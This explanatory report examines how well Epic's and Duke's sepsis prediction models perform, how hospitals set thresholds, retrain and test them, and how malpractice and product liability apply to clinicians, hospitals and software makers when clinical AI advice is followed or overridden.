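In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be customised locally. This is a fair answer for sepsis, because all three sepsis studies tested the first version. But more than 100 health organisations still used that version in August 2025, so the poor results remain relevant to them.

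Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the 2016 definition of sepsis based on organ failure, and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining.

The independent study that Epic cited is Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which each one's model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

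| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Catching 60% of cases with it would have meant roughly 6 to 13 false alarms for each correct alert, compared with about 3 to 7 for the second version. The second version also did better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test.

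These figures count each patient once, so they understate the work if the software alerts staff repeatedly. The researchers also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

The second version is clearly better, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and none of the four systems tested the new model without retraining it.

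### Results with and without retraining

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without retraining at three hospitals near Boston. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation once. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, with about six false alarms for each correct alert.

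Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, retrained the same version on about 250,000 encounters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the retrained model had an AUC of 0.89 in a silent test on 198,494 later encounters. The untuned model's AUC of 0.86 is close to that, and within the range for the four systems that had retrained the model.

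This suggests that much of the improvement came from Epic's new design, although the studies involved different patients and measured sepsis slightly differently. A hospital could settle the question for itself by running the standard and retrained models on the same patients without showing clinicians the output.

Retraining may matter more when a hospital looks at individual alerts. When each score was judged separately and sepsis had to follow within eight hours, the standard model's AUC at the three Boston-area hospitals fell to 0.62. The retrained model at Mass General Brigham achieved 0.84 with the same limit. But the researchers calculated these figures differently, and Tuttle and colleagues warn in a preprint that the results aren't directly comparable.

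### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Some models work well at a new hospital without retraining. Duke University in North Carolina built the Sepsis Watch model from its own 2014 and 2015 records. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021, the AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960. Two earlier tests on Duke patients had given 0.882 and 0.943, so the model did about as well in Ohio.

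The result weakens the claim that every hospital must retrain its model. But emergency patients may be easier to classify than inpatients. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC of Epic's second version was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Duke staff also carried out much of the Summa study. The model's predictions held up in Ohio, but because the study used past records, it could not test whether using them there made patients healthier.

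Summa would still have needed to choose its own threshold. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives figures for Summa's busiest emergency department. At a threshold of 0.1, the model would have sent 147 alerts a day and caught almost every case, but only about one alert in 47 would have been correct. At 0.6, it would have sent 29 alerts a day and caught 84% of cases, and one alert in five would have been correct. Few emergency departments could check 147 patients a day, but one with a large response team might choose a threshold between the two.

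### Changing thresholds and workflow

The strongest case for local control is that the right threshold can differ between hospitals. In the four-system study, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Part of this difference may come from retraining, which can change what a score means, so a hospital that retrains a model should choose its threshold again.

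One hospital may also need several thresholds. Saint Louis University Hospital set the first version to alert at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards, according to Aquino (2019). This was consistent with Epic's advice to match the threshold to the staff responding. The hospital was still collecting data to learn whether the alerts were as accurate in practice as in Epic's figures.

Workflow changes affect how the score is used, such as who receives the alert or how often it repeats. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend the practice. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the model's score-by-score AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Early alerts, which counted as false because sepsis did not follow within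 eight hours, had silenced later ones closer to the onset.

The simulation doesn't prove that muting harms patients. A second alert may add little if a nurse examines the patient after the first and keeps watching him, but if she dismisses the first because he looks well, the mute could hide an important warning. A hospital could reduce this danger by ending the mute early when the score rises sharply or the patient's blood pressure falls.

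Some useful changes need no new settings. Epic says the second version's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that first hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. A hospital like Michigan might help more patients by speeding up blood counts than by retraining the model.

### When local changes do harm

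Small hospitals may not have enough patients to retrain a model. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, Epic's recommended minimum of 35,000 encounters contains about 1,050 cases. A hospital with 70 cases a year would need 15 years to collect them, and by then its early records would describe treatments and laboratory equipment it no longer used. Such a hospital would probably do better to keep the standard model and choose its own threshold, or to retrain jointly with similar hospitals.

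Retraining can also teach a model a hospital's mistakes. The studies of the second version counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If physicians often overlook sepsis in elderly patients who have no fever, the hospital's records will label those patients as not septic, and the retrained model will learn to give similar patients low scores. Its AUC may rise, because the hospital will test it on the same records. To discover the problem, physicians need to read a sample of records from patients who never received antibiotics.

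A hospital that judges its settings by the number of complaints is likely to raise the threshold too far, because staff complain about false alarms but seldom hear of missed cases. The first version already missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan's threshold. Raising that threshold would have pleased the nurses and might have made a chart of daily alerts look better.

Local changes also make hospitals harder to compare. Under the thresholds in the table, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A nurse who moved between hospitals could misread the score, and a researcher who pooled the scores would get a meaningless result. The four-system study avoided this problem by comparing the sites at the thresholds where each caught 60% of cases. Hospitals could publish their results in the same way, along with the model version, the definition of sepsis and the date of the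 last change.

Harm from a bad setting may be hard to trace. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that nobody has to report poor care caused by faulty AI to a central body. The configuration error in the Kenyan trial, which switched AI Consult on for the wrong officers, was found in a study that was logging such breaches. At an ordinary hospital, staff might mistake the effects of a similar error for bad luck.

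### Testing a change

Before changing a setting, a hospital should run the old and new settings on the same recent patients. Patel and colleagues advise running a model silently before staff see its alerts, and the same precaution makes sense for a retrained version. The test patients should be more recent than the training patients. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained its model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

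The patients on whom the two settings disagree are more informative than the totals. Suppose a higher threshold removes 200 alerts, of which 190 were false. Physicians should read the records of the other ten patients. If staff had already started treating nine of them when the alerts fired, removing those alerts would probably do little harm. If all ten were still waiting for antibiotics, the hospital should probably keep the old threshold.

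The test should therefore separate the scores the model produced before clinicians first suspected sepsis from those it produced afterwards. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order. It didn't fall when they used orders for cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off, so a hospital should try more than one sign of suspicion. It should also try more than one definition of sepsis, because the same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions.

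After the change, the hospital can keep the old version running silently, as the four health systems did. If the new version begins to miss cases that the old one catches, the analyst will see it within weeks. She should track both the total number of alerts and the share of patients who have one, because the pandemic changed the two by very different amounts. She should also check whether staff respond, because a better threshold would do little for patients whose alerts nobody answered. At Saint Louis, staff acted on only about 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes.

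Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over five and a half months, but the pandemic more than doubled, within three weeks, the share of patients with alerts. An annual review would have been far too slow to catch that change. The hospital should decide in advance which results would lead it to restore the old setting, such as a rise in missed cases or a longer wait for antibiotics.

To learn whether a change helps patients, a hospital group could introduce it on randomly chosen wards first and compare them with the other wards on time to antibiotics, transfers to intensive care and deaths. A single small hospital would have too few deaths to detect a difference in death rates, but it could measure whether patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner. The four-system study was not designed to measure effects on deaths.

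## Clinician liability for following or overriding a recommendation

If a patient is harmed after a clinician follows or overrides a system's recommendation, the patient or their family may sue the clinician. They usually have to prove that the clinician was negligent, not just that the decision was wrong. A physician who took due care may therefore not be liable for dismissing an alert that turned out to be correct. Following an alert can still lead to liability if any competent colleague would have questioned it.

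### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts. The clinician must have owed the patient a duty of care, which she does once she treats him. She must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent professional would give in the circumstances. The patient must have suffered harm, and the breach must have caused it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American and German law both take this approach and generally require the patient to prove the claim. An American jury chooses between experts hired by each side, whereas a German court usually relies on an independent medical expert it appoints.

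*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes English law. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Judges also rely increasingly on clinical guidelines, so a doctor who departs from one should be ready to explain why.

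Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert for a man who has just returned from physiotherapy, and he turns out to have sepsis. She probably met the standard of care if she examined him, saw his heart rate settling and planned to check him again, but probably not if she dismissed the alert without looking at him. Even then, his family must prove that the delay harmed him.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients like him die when antibiotics come late, and 25 die when they come promptly. Prompt treatment would have saved 15 of the 40 who died after a delay, or 37.5%. English law requires proof that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so these figures alone would not prove the family's case. If only 15 died with prompt treatment, it would have saved 25 of the 40, or 62.5%. The statistics therefore support the family's case only if the delay more than doubles the risk of death. An English court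 considered a doubling test in a case about contraceptive pills, but Berz notes that judges are reluctant to accept population figures in place of proof about the individual. The family would also want evidence of how ill he was when the alert went off.

### When following or overriding leads to liability

A clinician is most likely to cause harm when she follows a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one. Her liability also depends on whether she gave the standard treatment, meaning what competent colleagues would normally give.

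*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) gives the example, reprinted in the blog post *Now Here Is An Issue It Will Take A While To Get* (2019), of a patient with ovarian cancer whose standard treatment is 15 mg of bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. An AI system recommends either that dose or a different one. According to MedTech Dive's summary, Price, Gerke and Cohen think current law protects physicians who follow the standard of care. The table applies that rule, assuming that only one of two doses is right for the patient and that a physician who overrides the system gives the other one.

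| The system recommends | Physician follows it | Physician overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, and is right | No harm from the decision | Harm; probably liable |
| Standard dose, and is wrong | Harm; probably not liable | No harm from the decision |
| Nonstandard dose, and is right | No harm from the decision | Harm; probably not liable |
| Nonstandard dose, and is wrong | Harm; probably liable | No harm from the decision |

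In both cases where the physician is probably liable, she gave a nonstandard dose, and the software's advice made no difference to her liability. A physician who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore use the system only to confirm what she already planned to do, and patients who needed an unusual dose would lose the benefit of its advice. Price and colleagues warned of this incentive.

The table is less useful for a sepsis alert, because more than one response could be acceptable under *Bolam*. One competent clinician might start antibiotics at once, while another might order a blood test and return in half an hour.

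Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, predicted that relying on AI to depart from standard care would become a defence well before physicians became liable for rejecting its advice. In Medical Economics (2025), Gerke still said that using AI for confirmation was safest, but thought jurors might come to see following its advice as reasonable even when that advice departed from standard care. Price and Cohen's *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them.

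### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate machine

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for not deferring to a machine that outperforms the average doctor. She can't tell from the machine's average performance how likely it is to be wrong about a particular patient, especially one from a minority group. Negligence depends on whether her decision was reasonable, and she may have had no way to judge whether to trust the machine.

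On this view, a doctor has a duty to follow a recommendation only if the system is accurate, has regulatory approval and suits the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service, must also have endorsed the system, and the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation. Even then, she may disagree if she can give a reason more specific than vague unease, such as evidence that the model works badly for patients like hers.

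A doctor can also be negligent for following an AI tool's recommendation. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE has endorsed the tool, relying on it is reasonable at first sight. Relying on it is harder to defend if the patient's other test results suggest a tumour, or if nobody has tested the tool on similar patients.

English law compares every doctor with a reasonably competent one, so a poor doctor can't excuse herself by pointing to her own record. This weakens Berz's claim that, because doctors differ in skill, a claimant must show that the machine would have done better than the particular doctor. The claim works better for an unusually skilled doctor, who may have good grounds for trusting her own reading of a scan.

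Whether physicians need an explanation is also debatable. They prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they can rely on regulators to apply clear standards. If regulators tested diagnostic models as strictly, a physician might reasonably follow a model's recommendation without an explanation. Berz responds that current approval of AI does not provide the same assurance.

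Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau took the opposing view in 2019, arguing in a passage Berz quotes that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians". English courts have already questioned doctors who failed to use available diagnostic technology when serious harm was possible but unlikely. If a model finds 90 of 100 cancers and radiologists find 80, a profession that ignores the model misses ten more cancers, and customary practice should not remain a defence indefinitely.

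The two sides partly agree. Berz accepts that using AI may become part of ordinary competence, and a duty to use a system does not require doctors to follow its recommendations. A radiologist could be negligent for never consulting a proven model but reasonable in disagreeing with it after a careful second look. The two sides disagree about a model that outperforms doctors in good trials but has no official endorsement and does not explain its recommendations. Froomkin and his colleagues might consider its record enough, but Berz would not.

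For now, Berz has the better argument. Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported, and an individual physician could not have discovered that at the bedside. But if NICE took five years to review a model that plainly saved lives, the delay would harm patients, and her rule would make it hard for them to sue doctors who had ignored the model.

### How mock jurors judge physicians

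Courts have given little guidance on these questions. In 2019, Price and colleagues found "essentially no case law", and Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) still called it sparse. Many malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court can take years. Researchers have therefore presented hypothetical cases to members of the public.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Each person read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.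 The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts German courts rely on. A higher rating means participants thought the decision was more reasonable. The article gives the physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

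| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Both groups of Americans rated rejecting nonstandard advice lower than accepting standard advice, although both result in standard care. They seem to have considered both whether the care was standard and whether the physician had followed the system. A physician who rejects standard advice neither provides standard care nor follows the system, and received the lowest rating in every group.

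The penalty for rejecting standard advice rather than accepting it fell from 1.90 points in the 2020 American sample to 0.71 in the 2023 one. The public may have become more sceptical of AI, or the two surveys may have attracted different people. Either way, the 2020 figures are not a reliable forecast for physicians.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied radiologists who miss something that AI finds. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that they gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. These were the results for the brain bleed.

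| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often it makes such errors | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports no statistically significant difference in perceived liability between a radiologist who used no AI and one whose AI also missed the bleed. AI that agreed with the radiologist therefore gave him no clear protection unless participants knew its error rate, but AI that contradicted him substantially damaged his defence.

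Bernstein suggests that people think AI gets everything right until they see its error rate. That may explain why participants blamed a radiologist who disagreed with the AI, but it explains less well why the error rate helped a radiologist who had agreed with it. Participants may have reasoned that if AI seldom misses a bleed, this one must have been hard to see.

The team then tested whether the order of work matters. In the experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, AI correctly flagged the brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Some participants read that he had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and others that he had looked both before and after seeing it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided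 with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when he had looked twice.

The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan first may remove much of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It also lets the radiologist form her own opinion, but in the invented case she missed the bleed both times. A hospital would need to test separately whether double reading catches enough extra bleeds to justify the time.

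### What the experiments leave out

Real jurors, unlike the study participants, hear from experts and discuss the evidence before reaching a verdict. In the cancer case, American participants rated accepting the nonstandard dose above 5 out of 7, even though it was five times the standard one. At a trial, an oncologist testifying for the patient would have explained how dangerous such a dose could be, and the physician's expert might have defended it.

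An average reasonableness rating of 4.55 also doesn't show how many juries would find the physician liable. The double-reading experiment asked only whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, whereas a real jury must also consider whether earlier detection would have prevented the injury. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants, many of whom had failed attention checks or not finished, but a court can't remove every juror who misunderstands the case.

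The experiments still have some use despite these limits, because even when a claim settles, the amount depends partly on what the lawyers think a jury would do. But the cancer studies concern only physicians whose hospitals had already adopted AI, so they can't show whether a hospital would reduce its risk by not using it. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a reply to Tobia and colleagues, points out that liability also influences which tools hospitals adopt and developers create.

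### Agreeing with AI for protection

A physician who expects jurors to punish her for disagreeing with AI may follow advice she thinks is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the double-reading study, told Penn State that if you are a radiologist and you wrongly disagree with AI, "this will be used against you." If a radiologist orders another scan to protect herself, it causes the patient anxiety and discomfort and adds expense.

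Some physicians already worry about their liability when they disagree with AI software. One family doctor quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a British survey, feared that a patient would sue him "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the software's. These comments don't show how often the fear changes treatment.

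Overriding a recommendation can sometimes reduce both the physician's legal risk and the harm to patients. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance that a decision causes harm from the chance that a jury blames the physician for it. Suppose a physician thinks the recommended dose is wrong for an unusual patient. If she followed the recommendation, 10 of 100 such patients would be harmed, and she would be liable to 20% of them, or two patients. If she overrode it, only three would be harmed, so even if she were liable to half of them, that would average 1.5 patients per 100.

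But suppose the override reduces the number of patients harmed from ten to six, rather than to three. She would then be liable to three patients instead of two, although four fewer would be harmed. In such cases the fear of liability pushes a physician towards the worse treatment. The AMA's delegates want legal protection for physicians who decline AI advice. That would remove this pressure, but if it also covered careless overrides, the patients harmed by those overrides would have no claim.

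Lawyers can reduce the problem by telling jurors how often the system raises false alarms. If only 20 of every 100 scans it flags contain a bleed, a radiologist who disagrees with a flag is usually right. Without that information, jurors would know about the one bleed she missed but not about the 80 flagged scans that were clear.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb the blame for systems they do not control. National Health Service guidance says that a professional must make the final decision and may be held legally responsible for it. But that professional did not choose the system's training data or threshold, and may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

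The clinician is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software's maker must usually identify a defect and prove that it caused the injury, which requires expensive experts. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer normally pays under vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' negligence, but a court must first find that she was at fault. Even if she loses no money, the finding can hurt her career, and clinicians involved in patient injuries sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress.

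Many physicians expect clinicians to be held responsible when they follow AI that turns out to be wrong. One physician interviewed about psychiatric AI said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. In a European survey reported in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for AI's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

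The argument is stronger on who gets sued than on who should be held liable. Negligence law does not hold a nurse responsible for a hidden software fault that no competent nurse could have noticed, so she should win if the court applies the standard properly. But a jury may expect her to have noticed the fault, or the hospital may settle and leave others thinking she was to blame. If she wins, the patient may get nothing unless he can win a claim against the hospital or the software maker.

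Lawton and colleagues suggest that software should show the likely results of each treatment instead of recommending one. For a patient with diabetes, it might predict his blood sugar and risk of a heart attack with and without insulin. He and his physician could then choose together, and the physician would have more reason to accept responsibility for the decision. This approach would suit treatment choices better than emergencies. A sepsis score of 90% has much the same effect as a recommendation to act, and a lawyer could still ask why the physician ignored it.

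### Override records as evidence

Good notes can protect a clinician who disagrees with a system. Berz traces the duty to keep records to the common law, regulation and professional guidance, including guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. She argues that doctors should record how they weighed the system's advice as well as what they decided. Price and colleagues advise physicians to ask their malpractice insurers whether their policies cover care that relies on AI.

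A useful note can be short. The nurse in the physiotherapy case could write that the patient had just walked back to bed, his blood pressure was normal and she would check him again in half an hour. She should also record the second check, because a plan she did not carry out would help the family's case more than her defence. If she writes the note after learning that he has sepsis, she should state that in the note.

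The software's log can be evidence in a lawsuit against a clinician. It may show that she dismissed an alert four seconds after it appeared. A lawyer could argue that she had no time to think, but she might have examined the patient just before she opened the record. The log could also help her defense by showing that the system sent 30 false alarms that night. Some radiology departments permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a jury may later see the mark that the radiologist dismissed.

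Logs can also count against a clinician who accepts recommendations, because approvals a few seconds apart suggest she did not read them. A hospital that requires reasons only for overrides will have little evidence that its staff considered the advice they accepted. For serious decisions, such as withholding treatment, it should ask for a short reason whether the clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. The US Senate bill's limits on sharing override data would not apply in a malpractice case.

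Missing records can hurt a hospital's defence. In *Keefe*, an English case about noise on ships, the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take noise measurements required by law. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a medical case, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant, who had no duty to keep it. Berz thinks courts could apply the same reasoning to AI. A hospital that deleted alert logs it had a duty to keep would then be in a weaker position than one with no duty to keep them.

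The EU AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but a patient may sue long after that. A hospital should therefore save the relevant logs as soon as it learns of a serious injury, along with the model version, the threshold and what the clinician saw on screen. A later update could otherwise make it impossible to reconstruct the advice the clinician followed or rejected.

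## Dividing liability between the maker and the hospital

A patient harmed by a wrong recommendation can sue the maker, the hospital, the clinician, or all three at once. Each will tend to blame the others. The maker may argue that the hospital chose a bad threshold, the hospital may argue that the maker sold it a faulty model, and both may argue that the clinician should have noticed the error. The law has rules for resolving these arguments, but few courts have applied them to clinical software.

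### Claims against the maker

American law gives the patient three main claims against a maker. The first is defective design, meaning the product was unsafe even though it worked as intended. Courts in some states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and courts in others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A sepsis model that displays "low risk" when a blood result is missing might fail both tests, because the maker could have made it display "not enough data".

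The second claim is failure to warn. If the maker knew that its model missed sepsis in patients on a common heart drug and told nobody, the patient can argue that a warning would have led staff to check him themselves. The third is negligence, which concerns the maker's conduct. A maker that released an update without testing it may have been negligent even if the original design was sound.

The hypothetical hospital's model misses 14 of 70 sepsis cases at the low threshold. A missed case alone does not prove a defect, so a patient among the 14 who sues must also show that a feasible design would have flagged him, that a warning would have changed his care, or that careful testing would have found the problem.

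The patient may also have to persuade the court that software is a product. Many states hold the seller of a defective product liable even if the seller was careful, but they do not extend this strict liability to services or information. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a law firm's review, reports that most American decisions suggest computerised information is not a product, but describes the question as far from settled. If a court decides that a sepsis score is information, the patient can still sue for negligence but must prove that the maker was careless.

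Federal law blocks some claims against device makers. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, generally protects a device's maker from state-law claims that would impose safety requirements different from FDA's. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier process, in which the maker shows that its product is similar to an existing one. Patients can usually still bring such claims over these devices. FDA does not review exempt software, so its maker has no such protection.

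### Lowe v. Cerner

The leading American case concerns a screen for entering medical orders rather than software that makes predictions. In April 2016, Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gallbladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center in Arlington. He had sleep apnoea, which makes breathing stop repeatedly during sleep, so his surgeon wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously after the operation. She entered the order in software made by Cerner, but the order did not take effect until 10 a.m. the next day, and Taylor suffered brain damage.

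Accounts differ on how the error happened. DOTmed, a trade news site, says the surgeon set the order to begin immediately and a defect in the screen changed the time. Boranian (2022), a lawyer writing on a drug and device law blog, says the surgeon chose "once" and "daily" from menus that defaulted to 10:00 each day, and that the software correctly displayed that time when it asked her to confirm. His version better fits the Fourth Circuit's summary of the claim in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), which is that the defects caused the surgeon to enter the later time inadvertently.

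Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer. She also sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging two design defects and a failure to warn users about them. In 2020, a federal trial court granted Cerner summary judgment, ruling for the company without a trial. Yeary (2020), on the same blog, describes the software as a "framework" of options and menus for its buyer to configure. She compares the buyer's choices to a physician's decision to use a drug outside its label, for which the manufacturer is not to blame.

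The appeals court reversed the decision in November 2022 by two votes to one. According to MedCity News' *Federal court says Cerner may be on the hook* (2022), the majority thought a jury could reasonably find two design defects that fell short of industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations. Boranian reports that the majority also found enough evidence for the failure-to-warn claim.

The majority's reasoning on causation may matter most for decision support. The trial court had required Lowe to eliminate other causes of the injury. The appeal court held that Virginia law does not require this, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. Cerner therefore could not avoid a trial just by showing that the surgeon had overlooked the time on the screen or that the hospital could have configured the software differently.

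The ruling allowed a jury to consider the claim against Cerner but did not find the company liable, and it applied one state's law to one product. A default start time is also easier for a jury to criticise than a sepsis score. Anyone can understand that an order for continuous monitoring should not wait until morning, but it is much harder to decide whether a model should have given a particular patient a score of 63 or 68. Still, the decision weakens the argument that a maker has no responsibility for a default that the hospital can change.

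### When the maker relies on the physician

The maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn the physician, not the patient. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which most American states accept, the physician weighs the warning against the patient's needs and tells the patient what he should know. If the maker gave the physician an adequate warning, the patient's failure-to-warn claim fails. The claim usually also fails if a better warning would not have changed what the physician did.

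Courts still apply the doctrine to devices. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama ruled in January that a company selling a blood-clot filter had no duty to warn a patient against leaving it in too long. The judge dismissed only part of the case.

The fit with decision-support software is poor in one respect, because a nurse does not choose a sepsis model and may never see its manual, whereas a surgeon chooses a filter and can read its instructions before the operation. The maker's documents go to the hospital's committee or its IT department. If the maker warns in those documents, but not on the screen, that the score is unreliable when a blood result is missing, it has left the hospital to pass the warning on.

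Makers can argue that a hospital is better placed to train its own staff. This is reasonable for a complicated warning about local laboratory delays, but less convincing when the maker could put the warning beside the score. The doctrine also covers only warnings, so a maker whose software displays "low risk" without enough data may still be liable for the design, even if its manual describes the problem thoroughly.

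A maker can also argue more broadly, as in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, that its software only supplies information and that the physician makes the decision. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic in 2015, some months after his father died of a heart condition. The clinic, run by Isaac Health under a licence from HeartWise, gave patients up to 31 physical tests and used software to turn the results into a report. Sampson later died, and his widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, Isaac Health and two physicians.

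The trial court granted all the defendants summary judgment, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, and she appealed. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court of Alabama's opinion in that appeal, quotes a description of HeartWise's role, reproduced by FindLaw, under which the company ensures that staff enter the data accurately but does not interpret the report. The clinic's staff have full discretion over treatment, and the program is for screening, not diagnosis.

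That division of work makes sense if the physician examines the underlying results, but less so if the clinic bought the software so that its physicians would not have to. The licensing agreement said that the tests were meant to help detect early signs of heart and blood-vessel disease. A company that promotes its product for that purpose should expect a normal report to reassure physicians, even if the contract leaves the decision to them.

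### Claims against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence or for that of its employees. The hospital itself might be negligent if it bought a model without checking how it performed elsewhere, changed a threshold without testing the change, or ignored nurses who reported that the alerts had stopped. The patient must show that a reasonably careful hospital would have acted differently and that doing so would have prevented the injury.

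The standard of care changes as evidence accumulates. In 2019, few people outside Epic could have known how badly its first sepsis model performed. After the Michigan study of 2021, a hospital that kept using the model without testing it had a weaker excuse. A patient's lawyer could also point to the Joint Commission's guidance on monitoring AI, although it is voluntary. In England, the hazard logs required by DCB0129 and DCB0160 could show whether the maker or the hospital had known about a fault.

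It is safer for a hospital to test a model, act on the results and record its reasons than to avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against itself. If an analyst finds that the model misses a third of cases in one ethnic group and the committee does nothing, her report will be strong evidence for a patient who sues. But a hospital that doesn't test can't count on ignorance as a defence, because failing to test may itself be negligent.

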